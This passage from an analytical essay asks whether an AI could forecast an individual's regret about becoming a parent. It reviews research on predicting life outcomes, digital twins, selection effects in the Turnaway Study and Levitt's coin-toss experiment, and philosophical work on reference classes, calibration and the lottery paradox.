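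Cantrell and colleagues note several limits to their results. A researcher working on a single outcome could tailor a model to it, although the team's automated models did about as well as the Challenge winners on the outcomes both predicted. The team left out newer methods, such as models pretrained on many other tables of data. Their results so far come from half the sample, 2,121 families, and larger datasets might allow better predictions. They also predicted six years ahead, while social services often predict weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier.

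Nadia's question covers ten years, which is probably harder to predict. The test was also easier because the models were trained and scored on children of the same generation, whereas a forecast of Nadia's regret at 44 has to rely on people who became parents at least ten years before her.

### Predicting the next event in a life

Most of these models represent a life as a table of facts and ignore the order of events. Some newer models represent it as a sequence of events, much as a language model represents a text as a sequence of words. An early example, life2vec, was trained on the official records of six million Danes. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that it predicted deaths with about 78% accuracy, better than simpler models.

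In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) needed data on far fewer people because they started with a language model that had already learned from ordinary text how things like apprenticeships and certificates are related. They wrote out the lives of about 65,000 participants in a German panel survey as lists of dated events, such as starting a job, marrying, having a child and receiving a diagnosis. They trained the model on four fifths of these people and tested it on the rest. The model had to predict what would happen next in someone's life, and when, from the events up to a random point.

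LifeSentence predicted the right type of event in 61.6% of cases, and both the event and the person's age in 35.3%. The strongest older method, which combines many decision trees, got 58.2% and 15.0%. A logistic regression got 52.9% and 8.6%. So the language model was much better at timing but only slightly better at predicting what would happen.

Some of these events are easy to predict. In Germany, the start of military service is nearly always followed by its end, and the researchers assumed that anyone without a recorded early retirement retired at 67. All the models did worse between the ages of 20 and 30, when many things happen at once.

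LifeSentence can't yet predict that a person will not regret a choice. Its 20 types of event don't include regret, and it generates one future for each person instead of a range of futures with probabilities. Liu and colleagues say it needs calibrated estimates of uncertainty before anyone applies it to individuals.

### Who will have a child?

The outcome closest to Nadia's situation is whether someone will have a child. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

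The competitors had two sources of data. One was a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, which asked about topics such as health, values, relationships and whether they intended to have children. The other was the official registers for the whole population. These provided decades of data on the jobs, incomes, homes and relatives of four million people to train on, but nothing on what those people wanted.

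The competition scored models by F1, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did, and recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model had identified:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 score of 0.76. The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 score of 0.59.

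That comparison slightly favors the survey, because 22% of people in its sample had a child, compared with 15% in the registers, and F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. Adjusting for this lowered the survey model's score to between 0.63 and 0.68. The survey model also made smaller errors than the register model when predicting for the same people. Data from about a thousand survey respondents were therefore at least as useful for this prediction as four million register entries.

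Much of the survey's advantage came from the question about intentions. A regression that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64, and just 38% of the submitted survey models beat it. When the researchers removed intentions from two of the models, performance dropped substantially, even though the models still had the other survey answers.

Two more sophisticated methods, a model that treated lives as sequences and a language model trained on lives written out as text, each scored 0.57 on the register data, slightly below the best decision trees. Data on more people would not have helped much either, since the gains became marginal after about 100,000 people.

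To predict regret, an AI should probably ask people what they want before it collects their tax records. But Nadia has no settled intention to report, and intentions may be less useful for predicting regret than for predicting births. An intention to have a child helps bring about the birth because people act on it, but nobody can act on an intention not to regret something in the same way.

### Digital twins

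An AI that has talked with Nadia for months has another kind of data, a detailed record of her opinions and habits. We can test how useful such a record is for prediction by looking at digital twins, which are models designed to answer questions as a particular person would.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, preferences and background. They then invited these people to take part in 19 new experiments, on topics such as privacy, hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation, and asked the twins the same questions. Across the experiments, they compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes.

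They measured accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, with the gap expressed as a share of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one sixth of the scale and the accuracy is 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which would be 1 if the two rose and fell exactly in line and 0 if there were no such relation.

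| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers barely improved the twins' accuracy. The twins did no better than a model given only facts such as age, sex, income and political party, and barely better than one given no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9%, so a score of 75% is only about 12 points better than chance.

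The twins do somewhat better when measured by correlation. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while a twin might answer 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point each time, but only the twin puts the two people in the right order. This ability, called discrimination, is useful for forecasting regret because a forecaster can correct answers that are all one point too high by comparing them with what people really said.

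For a question with a correlation of 0.20, though, even the best straight-line correction would give an R² of only about 0.04 (0.20²). Peng and colleagues also tried other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best correlation, 0.232, from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. Twins did worse on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable than the other, and "Do you regret having your child?" is a question of that kind.

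### Why interview-based twins scored higher

Earlier twins seemed much better. Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), these twins scored 0.83 on questions from a long-running American survey, or 0.86 with survey answers added.

These figures are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. Park's team asked participants the same questions again two weeks later, and divided the twin's accuracy by how accurately the person reproduced their first answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found, in a test before the 19 experiments, that the twins with 500 answers were 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% as accurate as people repeating their own answers.

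Adjusting for people's inconsistency is reasonable, since no model can predict an answer that changes at random. But the adjustment doesn't separate knowledge of the individual from knowledge of people in general. Park's model already scored 0.74 with only demographic facts.

The interview study also reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated them differently. It correlated each person's answers with their twin's across many questions, while Peng's team correlated people's answers with their twins' across many people, separately for each question.

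The first method can give a high score to a model that has no information about the individual. Suppose most people strongly agree that honesty matters, have no strong feelings about jazz and dislike queueing. A model that answers 6, 4 and 2 for everyone will match the pattern of nearly every person's answers, even though it can't be used to identify who likes jazz.

Nadia needs a forecaster that does well by the second method. An AI could correctly predict that parents are more likely to complain of tiredness than to regret having children, without being able to predict which parents will have regrets.

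The interviews may still contain something that questionnaires miss. They raised the relative score from 0.74 with demographic facts to 0.83, a much bigger gain than Peng's team found. Some of the interview questions may have overlapped with the test questions, which outsiders can't check because the transcripts are not public. But if the gain is real, it is a reason to think long conversations with Nadia could be more informative than a form.

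In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested twins built on several more recent models with the 500-answer dataset and found much the same pattern. Correlations across a person's answers were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 and no better than chance for about half of the tasks. The twins predicted a personality trait nearly as well from answers related to it as from the full record, so, as with births, the relevance of the information mattered more than the amount.

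Better use of the same data can also improve predictions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full transcript of a person's answers with a learned summary of what was relevant to each task. The share of answers that a small model predicted exactly rose from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. This gain in exact matches doesn't show whether the model became better at telling people apart. A test from November, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), found that models often stay close to what they would predict for anyone, so a low average error doesn't prove that a prediction is specific to the person.

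### Satisfaction and preferences between lives

Whether Nadia will regret having a child depends on how she judges her life as a whole. Two studies from 2026 cover questions closer to that judgment than those about hiring or misinformation.

In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) gave six language models written profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. The profiles covered topics such as work, family, financial health, religion and sense of control, and the models had to predict each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. All six correctly predicted that people with higher incomes are more satisfied on average. But among people with similar incomes, the spread in the models' predictions was 24% to 60% smaller than the spread in people's actual satisfaction.

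A forecaster who knows little about what makes people differ should make predictions close to the average, so this narrowing is not necessarily a fault. If the best available predictions have an R² of 0.16, for example, their spread should be 40% of the real spread (the square root of 0.16). Ordinary regressions also narrowed the range. Powdthavee mainly tested the spread of the predictions, which doesn't show how accurate they were for each person.

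Treating the predictions as forecasts of what will happen is a problem because the models often gave wrong estimates of how many people had very low or very high satisfaction.

The other study, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), showed Americans pairs of life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and asked "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The stories covered a person's work, family, friendships, income and death. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the same choices.

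Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 predicted a stranger's choice better than another person's choice did, with a correlation of 0.33 to 0.36, which corresponds to agreement about two thirds of the time.

GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices mostly by picking the story that the majority preferred. After allowing for careless or wavering answers, the researchers estimated that 80% of people really prefer one story in a typical pair and 20% prefer the other, and that GPT-5.4 picks the majority's favourite in 86% to 92% of pairs. They then told the model each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and in another test added the person's answers to eight questions about topics such as work, money and risk. Neither meaningfully improved the results. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot establish whether a language model can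 reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

If that carried over to parenthood, an AI could tell Nadia how most people would feel about a life like the one she is considering, more accurately than a friend who knows only their own reaction. It would be much worse at telling her whether she would be in the minority who feel differently. These people were also using their existing values to choose between complete lives they could read about in advance, whereas Nadia would be judging one life while living it, after it had changed her.

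### Are lives unpredictable, or are the data poor?

Freiesleben and Zezulka find that the low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge don't show that individual lives are unpredictable. Supporting that conclusion would require showing that the models were varied enough, and had enough data, to come close to the best possible prediction. It would also require showing that the data left out nothing important and that the researchers had measured the outcome properly.

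The Challenge tested a wide variety of models, 160 in all. But it had about 13,000 variables for only 4,242 families, which made it hard for any method to separate real patterns from coincidences. The families were also poorer than average, and the children were teenagers, whose lives are less settled than those of adults. In a study of people in their forties, models predicted hourly wages with an R² of 0.53.

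Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, focusing on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted wrongly. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe three sources of error. Some facts were in the data but were measured too crudely or recorded wrongly. Others were missing, such as the strong support one girl had outside her immediate family. The third source was events that happened after the last survey.

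All three would affect a forecast for Nadia. An AI may know that she has a partner but not how they would split the night-time childcare. She may never have mentioned the neighbour who would end up looking after the child twice a week. Better questions could fix both problems, but they could not reveal whether she will be divorced by 40 or whether the child will be ill.

Researchers can find out how much of the error comes from chance by estimating the best score any model could reach. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that better methods could still help if current accuracy is far below that limit, but probably can't if it is already close, even if accuracy is low.

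Sivak and colleagues simulated births in a population where, apart from chance, only age, having a partner and wanting a child mattered. Couples who wanted a child started trying at once, but some conceived in the first month and others took years. Some pregnancies miscarried, and some couples had a child because contraception failed. A model that had all the relevant facts about these simulated people still made mistakes. Its F1 score for the survey sample was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception.

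The best real model scored 0.76. Chance in conception and pregnancy therefore explains part of its error, and the rest comes from poor data, poor methods or other kinds of chance, such as losing a job or meeting someone. The true limit is uncertain, because health or genetic data might make some of this "chance" predictable, while real couples are less decisive than the simulated ones. But the study shows that births are partly predictable, and that even perfect data about people's wishes and circumstances would not make them fully so.

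None of the research described here gives such an estimate for regret. Accuracy is limited partly because people don't always give the same answer twice. In the study of life stories, people who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice only 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49. If parents' answers about regret were equally inconsistent, no model could have an R² above 0.49 for a single answer, however much information it had about them. Asking the same parents several times would raise that limit.

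### What an AI might manage for regret

If the base rate of regret for Nadia's choice is 11%, a well-calibrated model with an R² of 0.03, the median in the study of 484 outcomes, would give forecasts that typically differ from 11% by about five percentage points. Most people's predicted chance of no regret would be between 84% and 94%. With an R² of 0.19, the score for school grades, the typical difference would be about 14 points, so the model would predict a serious risk of regret for some people and almost none for others.

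A model can also be very informative about a few people even if its average score is low. Suppose it correctly estimated a 60% chance of regret for each of 20 of the 1,000 parents and a 10% chance for each of the other 980. Its R² would be just 0.05, but its prediction would be very important to those 20 people because they would be more likely than not to feel regret.

We don't know which of these is realistic for regret, because a model's accuracy on grades, births or opinions doesn't establish how well it would predict regret. A proper test would record an AI's forecasts for several thousand people before they became parents, then ask those people ten years later whether they wished they had chosen otherwise. The AI would have to beat both the base rate and a simple regression on one or two questions, such as how much each person had wanted a child, because most of the elaborate models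 in this section barely improved on that kind of benchmark.

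## Would the person have regretted the other option?

The regret rates for parents come from people who mostly, presumably, wanted to become parents, whereas Nadia hasn't decided. People tend to choose options that suit them, so those who chose an option may regret it less often than other people would have. An AI that ignores this selection effect can mislead Nadia about her own chance of regret, even if it quotes the rate accurately.

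Let *N*(*A*) mean that a person would not regret option *A* if they took it. It can be true of people who never take *A*. A survey of people who chose *A* estimates

P(*N*(*A*) | chose *A*)

but Nadia needs

P(*N*(*A*) | *K*)

where *K* is again what the AI knows about her.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Of 100 people considering some option, 60 are keen and 40 are hesitant. If they took it, 95% of the keen people and 75% of the hesitant people would not regret it. In the event, 54 keen people and 12 hesitant people take it. The share of these 66 people who have no regret is

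(54 × 0.95 + 12 × 0.75) ÷ 66 = 60.3 ÷ 66 ≈ 91%

If all 100 had taken it, 87% would not have regretted it. The 91% figure is true of the people who made the choice, but a hesitant person has a 75% chance of not regretting it. Her risk of regret is therefore 25%, not the 9% she would infer from that figure.

Hesitant people are also the most likely to ask, since keen people mostly go ahead without asking. If 80% of the people who ask an AI about the option are hesitant, the chance of no regret among everyone who asks is 79% (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 95%). An AI that told them all "91%" would overstate their average chance by 12 percentage points.

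If earlier researchers recorded who was hesitant before choosing, the AI can give Nadia the figure for hesitant people. That may not remove the whole effect, because the 12 hesitant people who went ahead may have had something the other 28 lacked, such as a helpful grandmother nearby. To learn how the 28 would have fared, researchers need cases in which something other than people's own judgement decided which option they took.

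### The Turnaway Study

Abortion clinics in the United States set a limit on how far into pregnancy they will perform an abortion. The Turnaway Study compared women who had an abortion just before the limit with women who were turned away because they were just past it. ANSIRH, a research group at the University of California, San Francisco, recruited nearly 1,000 women at 30 clinics from 2008 to 2010 and interviewed them by phone every six months for five years (*Introduction to the Turnaway Study*, 2022).

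*Does abortion reduce self-esteem and life satisfaction?* covers 413 women who had an abortion shortly before the clinic's limit, 254 who had one in the first trimester, and 210 whom the clinics turned away. Of those 210, 161 gave birth, 44 had an abortion elsewhere and 5 miscarried. Biggs, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Turnaway Study*, say that similar women did or did not receive an abortion "almost at random". The 161 who gave birth are especially informative about selection because they had a child without having chosen to.

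*Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion* (Rocca, Samari et al., 2020) analysed the answers of the 667 women who had an abortion. At each interview, about 95% said it had been the right decision for them, with "don't know" counted as a no. The better-known figure of 99% at five years comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the women and for missing interviews.

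According to the Guttmacher Institute's *One Week Later, Women Denied an Abortion Feel More Regret*, 41% of women who had an abortion near the gestational limit reported regret a week later, while 90% reported relief. Both feelings faded over time, and after five years the average level of regret was 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4.

The model estimated that, five years later, 2.1% of women who had found the decision very difficult did not think the abortion had been right, compared with 0.2% of those who had not found it difficult. The risk was about ten times as high, though still low. The researchers had asked about difficulty about a week after the abortion, so they tested indecision as a predictor over a much longer period than the two weeks in the Canadian study.

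Rocca, Kimport and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States* that the researchers couldn't ask the women who gave birth whether having an abortion had been the right decision. They asked instead whether the women still wished they could have had one. Snyder (2021), in *Five years later*, quotes the results from a book on the study by Diana Greene Foster, one of the researchers. A week after the clinic turned them away, 65% still wished they could have had the abortion. That fell to 12% after the birth, 7% at the child's first birthday and 4% after five years.

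Snyder, who campaigns against abortion, also notes that after five years, 2% of the mothers who raised the child still wished they could have had the abortion, compared with 15% of those who placed the child for adoption. Attachment to the child probably explains part of this difference. Snyder (2024) quotes a mother who now asks "how could it pass my head to have an abortion".

These women had gone to a clinic to avoid having a child, so they were more reluctant than Nadia. If reluctance beforehand usually led to lasting regret, we would expect far more than 4% to wish, five years later, that they had had the abortion. The selection effect for parenthood may therefore be smaller than the invented example suggests.

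There are several reasons not to rely heavily on the 4%. It amounts to six women at most. The 44 who found an abortion elsewhere may have been the most determined to have one, and their absence would make the remaining group look more accepting. The question was also hard to answer yes to, because a mother who would choose a childless life if she could start again might still refuse to say she wishes she had aborted her five-year-old. And the women who did say yes were not quite expressing regret, because the clinics had made the choice for them.

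The women's acceptance also did not mean that having the child had done them little harm. ANSIRH reports that women who could not get an abortion had almost four times the odds of falling below the federal poverty level. Those who gave birth reported more chronic pain over the five years, and two women died from pregnancy-related causes, so no later survey could ask them about regret. The women whom the clinics had turned away had more anxiety and stress at first, but within a year their mental health was similar to that of the women who got abortions.

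### Who took part, and who stayed

Critics have focused on how few women took part. Only 37.5% of eligible women agreed to participate, and 85% of those completed the first interview, so about 32% of eligible women completed it. *The Turnaway Study is Unreliable* puts the figure at 31% and argues that such a low rate makes self-selection overwhelmingly likely. National Catholic Register's *Pro-Life Advocates Criticize Study Claiming Most Women Don’t Regret Their Abortions* quotes David Reardon, a researcher who opposes abortion, who calculated that only 17% of the women invited were still taking part at the end. The Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Fact Sheet* adds that clinic staff decided whom to invite.

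Biggs and colleagues reply that the clinics had to approach every woman they turned away. For the other groups, staff could choose when to recruit, but while recruiting they had to approach every eligible woman. Participation ranged from under 30% to 80% across clinics, according to *Perceived stress and emotional social support among women*, and the findings were generally the same at clinics where more women took part. That is a useful check, because self-selection should bias the results less where most women agree to participate. The women who had abortions also resembled American abortion patients in general, except that more of them were poor.

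Rocca and colleagues found that 72% of the women who had abortions stayed in the sample for the final two years. (Reardon's 17% is a share of everyone invited, so it is much lower.) Those who dropped out had given much the same answers at the first interview as those who stayed. This comparison would miss a woman who was content at first, came to regret the abortion and dropped out without having shown any regret in her interviews.

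A rough calculation shows how much non-participation could matter. Suppose 5% of the women who took part thought the abortion had been wrong or weren't sure, and the women who did not take part were three times as likely to think so. Then about 12% of all the women would have thought it wrong or been unsure (0.32 × 5% + 0.68 × 15%). Most women would still have thought the abortion right, but a forecaster should not treat 95% as exact, let alone 99%.

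Other critics object to the question itself. *The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women’s Satisfaction* argues for finer scales than yes, no and don't know, and uses them in a survey of 1,000 American women aged 41 to 45. These would help distinguish slight doubt from bitter regret. But the respondents were people who volunteer to fill in online questionnaires for small rewards, so self-selection is a concern there too.

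### Letting a coin decide

In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) describes a way to randomise big decisions with people's consent. His website invited people struggling with a decision to let a coin toss settle it. They picked a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", and a computer tossed the coin. Heads usually meant making the change and tails meant not making it. Levitt analysed 22,511 tosses and surveyed people two and six months later. Some participants named a friend or relative who could confirm what they had done.

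After two months, 63% of those who replied had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. For decisions that independent raters considered important, such as quitting a job, breaking up, moving or having a child, the figure was 56%.

People who made an important change were about one point happier on a ten-point scale after six months than people who did not. But they may have differed in other ways to begin with. So Levitt compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whatever they then did, since only chance separated these groups:

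effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

The coin-toss experiment estimates how making an important change affects the happiness of people undecided enough for a coin to sway them. Heads raised the share who made a change by 11 percentage points. Making the change raised happiness by an estimated 2.2 points after six months, with a plausible range from 0.9 to 3.4, but had no clear effect after two months.

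Levitt came close to measuring regret when he asked people whether they would make the same decision again if they could go back. He asked this only at two months, and scored yes as 1, no as 0 and other answers as 0.5. The average for important decisions was 0.89, and people who had made the change scored just 0.03 higher than people who had not. The coin comparison gave a much larger difference, of 0.29 in favour of changing. A survey that compared the two groups would have suggested that both options led to about equal regret, although for people on the fence, changing apparently led to much less. So selection can hide a difference between options as well as make a popular option look safer than it is.

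Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about changing their lives. But when the important decisions are considered individually, only quitting a job and breaking up had a statistically significant effect on happiness at six months. The estimates for single decisions are very imprecise. For example, the coin had almost no effect on whether people moved house within two months, and dividing by that near-zero effect produced an estimate of 56 points on the ten-point happiness scale.

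The most relevant row for Nadia is "Should I have a child?", which 415 people asked. Heads made them about 19 percentage points more likely to say they had gone ahead. The estimated effect on happiness after six months was −0.45 points, but the plausible range runs from about −3 to +2, so Nadia can learn almost nothing from it. Six months is also too soon, because someone who conceived after the toss would still have been pregnant and would not yet have had the experience that makes the choice transformative.

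The participants were also unusual. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and all were willing to consult a coin toss about a personal decision. Levitt compared participants' replies with those of their friends and found that people who had followed the coin toss were somewhat more likely to answer the surveys. He estimates that this may account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at two months, and 25% to 30% at six months. He found less sign of bias in the estimated effects on happiness, but calls his results "merely suggestive".

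### Content either way

One way to evaluate a law or policy is to ask whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this test can fail to give a single answer when a choice is transformative, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They suggest that a measure of welfare might settle which option is better, although there are serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared on one scale.

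The Turnaway figures fit this description. Both groups of women wanted abortions, a clinic's rule determined who got one, and most women in each group came to accept the life that followed. Ethika Politika's *Abortion Study Provides Incomplete Picture* (2015) quotes Foster as saying that about 5% of the women who had the baby still wished they hadn't, and that "the rest of them adjust". The article takes this to mean that the other 95% were happy they had the baby, which is more than Foster said.

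An AI advising one of these women before her appointment could have made a good forecast by saying, "If you have the abortion, you will probably think in five years that it was right." It would also have been a good forecast to say, "If you have the baby, you will probably not wish in five years that you had had the abortion." Given alone, the first sounds like advice to have the abortion and the second like advice to have the baby.

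Paul and Sunstein's point holds even when the two chances of regret differ a little. Suppose Nadia had a 90% chance of no regret as a parent and a 93% chance if she stayed childless. The parent would be judging by a parent's values and the childless woman by her own, so the three-point gap wouldn't establish that childlessness was the better life for her. (Whether later contentment can justify a choice at all is a further question.)

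A larger gap would at least give her some information about her risk of regret, but a forecast for only one option cannot show that gap. Suppose that, among the 100 people in the invented example, 60% of the keen ones and 90% of the hesitant ones would not regret declining the option.

| | No regret if they take it | No regret if they decline it |
|---|---|---|
| Keen people | 95% | 60% |
| Hesitant people | 75% | 90% |
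| Those who actually chose each option | 91% | 85% |

A hesitant person is more likely to regret taking the option (25%) than declining it (10%). A survey would find only the figures in the bottom row, which make taking the option look safer for everyone.

A useful forecast must therefore compare P(*N*(*A*) | *K*) with P(*N*(*B*) | *K*), where *B* is the alternative. Both probabilities must concern someone like Nadia and the same kind of regret at the same later date. Surveys of parents can supply at most one of them. The other has to come from people who were as undecided as she is and stayed childless, and the AI needs some reason to think that the two groups did not already differ in ways that affect regret. If it has only the parents' figure, it should tell her that it doesn't know whether she would be less likely to regret staying childless.

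## When does a statistical forecast justify a belief about one person?

Suppose researchers followed several thousand parents for ten years, and an AI built two models from the parents' answers. One model groups people by age and job, and gives Nadia a 94% chance of not regretting having a child. The other groups people by how ambivalent they were before having a child, and gives her 78%. Both models are well calibrated. (These figures and the later ones about Nadia's groups are invented.) The AI has to decide which figure, if either, to give her.

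### One person, several groups

The two figures can both be true because each is the share of people without regret in a different group that Nadia belongs to. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 100 are in both.

| | People | No regret | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's age and job, not ambivalent | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Nadia's age and job, ambivalent | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| Ambivalent, different age or job | 900 | 695 | 77% |

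In the top two rows combined, 940 of 1,000 people had no regret, so the first model's 94% forecast for that group is calibrated. In the bottom two rows combined, 780 of 1,000 had no regret, which matches the second model's 78% forecast. Nadia is in the middle row, where 85% had no regret.

Nobody could have worked out the 85% from the other two figures. Of the 1,000 people who share Nadia's age and job, 60 had regrets. If all 60 were among the 100 ambivalent people in the middle row, only 40 of those 100 would have had no regrets. If none of the 60 were ambivalent, the whole row would have been free of regret. So the two calibrated figures are compatible with any no-regret rate from 40% to 100% for people like Nadia.

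The AI should not always use the narrowest group, because each further fact about Nadia, such as her country or her childhood, makes the group smaller, until it contains only Nadia, whose outcome nobody knows yet. Even with 100 people in the group, the 85% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

A person belongs to many groups with different rates of regret, and the data don't show which group is the right one to use. This is the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) separates two versions of it. The metaphysical version is a problem for theories on which Nadia has one true probability of regret, while the epistemic version concerns how a forecaster should choose a group.

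Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every major theory of probability faces the problem. He treats conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, there is one probability that Nadia will have no regret given her age and job, and another given her ambivalence, but none that is independent of such facts. This removes the contradiction between the two probabilities but leaves open which facts the AI should use. Devanesan (2023) argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that calling the figure a degree of confidence doesn't solve the problem either, because the forecaster still has to decide which facts should shape that confidence.

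In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, Sharadin (2019) finds the same difficulty in predicting what patients want. A modeller has to decide which facts to include and how to weight them, and several reasonable models may result.

### Testing forecasts against groups

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, instead lets a forecaster give each individual any probability, then compares the forecasts with what happened, using increasingly strict tests.

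Suppose it rains every other day, and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. The forecaster passes two tests, because the average forecast matches the share of wet days and half of the days given 50% are wet. But if the wet days are the odd-numbered ones, the forecaster fails a test restricted to those days, since it rained on all of them. The strictest test covers every group of days that can be picked out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid calls forecasts "valid" relative to that information if they are based on it and pass this test.

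The 94% forecast is valid for an AI that knows only Nadia's age and job, but not for one that also knows she is ambivalent, because only 85% of the people who match her on all three had no regret. The 78% forecast is likewise invalid once the AI knows her age and job. Dawid advises using the more detailed information when one has it, which here means telling her 85%.

Dawid also proves that two forecasters with the same information must end up giving nearly the same probabilities if both sets of forecasts are valid. But this is only true in the long run. Someone could change the forecast for Nadia alone without failing any of the tests, so they cannot establish that her own figure is right. (Dawid doesn't think there are any objective individual risks for it to match.)

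Using more information also makes it harder to produce valid forecasts. Dawid suggests that a forecaster may do better to rely on a few simple facts, and he warns that judgements based on very detailed personal information can be far from valid, even when experienced professionals are very confident in them. An AI that has read months of Nadia's messages should take this seriously.

Multicalibration is a more practical version of Dawid's strict test. A model is multicalibrated if its average forecast matches the outcome rate in every group on a long list. The groups can overlap but must be large enough to check. The model's average forecast would be 94% for Nadia's age and job group, 78% for the ambivalent group and 85% for people in both, if all three groups were on the list.

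The model could be badly wrong about the overlap if nobody listed it. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that training a model this way may miss groups that nobody specified. Checking the groups also takes a lot of data. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) uses prediction tasks with known exact probabilities and finds that estimates of this kind of error approach the correct values as the sample grows.

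### When two models disagree

Two multicalibrated models can still give different probabilities for Nadia. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how to use such a disagreement to improve the models.

Their method first finds the people for whom the two models give substantially different probabilities, and splits them into two groups by which model gives the higher probability. If the models disagree about many people, at least one of these groups will be large. The models' average forecasts for that group differ, so they can't both match the group's actual outcomes, and at least one model must be wrong. The method then corrects the faulty model's forecasts for the group and repeats the process.

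Suppose the AI's two models differ substantially only about the 100 people in the middle row. One model puts their chance of no regret at 94% and the other at 78%, while 85% of them actually had no regret. The method lowers the first model's forecasts for these people by nine points and raises the second's by seven, so both forecasts are then 85%.

Each correction reduces a model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process ends after a limited number of rounds. By then the models give nearly the same forecast for almost everyone. The amount of data needed depends on how closely the forecasts have to match, not on how complicated the models are or how many facts they use about each person.

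Roth and colleagues emphasise that the method guarantees agreement but not truth. Perhaps each of the 100 people had an 85% chance of no regret, or perhaps 85 of them were always going to be content and the other 15 to have regrets. The outcomes would look the same either way, so no amount of data about outcomes alone could show which was true.

They also consider Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom the models still disagree. Because there are few such people, an institution can give each case more attention or use whichever forecast is more favorable to Kasey. The second option makes sense if Kasey is hoping for parole, but Nadia has nothing to gain from the more favorable forecast. If the AI's models still disagreed about her, the AI would do better to give her both figures and explain what each is based on.

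### Very likely, but should anyone believe it?

Even if the AI settles on a figure, it needs further justification to go from "85% likely" to "you will not regret it". Few people would draw that conclusion at 85%. So suppose a much better model gave Nadia a 99% chance of no regret, which is far more certainty than the research on predicting individual lives leads us to expect.

Smith discusses the lottery paradox in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*. A fair lottery has 10,000 tickets and one winner. The draw has taken place, but Smith hasn't heard the result. If the odds justify him in believing that ticket 5472 has lost, they justify the same belief about every other ticket. He could then conclude that every ticket has lost, although he knows that one has won.

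The AI would have a similar problem if it gave each of 1,000 people a 99% chance of not regretting their choice. If it justifiably believed of each person that they would not regret it, it could conclude that none of the 1,000 would, even though it should expect about ten of them to.

One response is to accept each belief and deny that we can always combine justified beliefs. This fits a popular view, which Smith describes in *Justification, Normalcy and Evidential Probability*, that a belief is justified if it is likely enough to be true given one's evidence. The view is attractive because we don't usually demand certainty, and it is hard to see what justification could require beyond a low risk of error. If "likely enough" means at least 95%, the AI could justifiably believe outright that Nadia will not regret having a child if the probability of that is 99%, but not if it is 94% or 85%.

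Smith rejects this view, and others agree with him that outright belief takes more than a high probability. Much of the debate concerns evidence in court, which Ross surveys in *Recent work on the proof paradox*. In one standard case, a bus injures a pedestrian, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on that route. In another, 100 televisions are taken from a shop during a riot, 99 of them stolen, and the police stop Joel with one of the 100. Many people think that a court should not find against the company or Joel on this evidence alone, although both are probably responsible.

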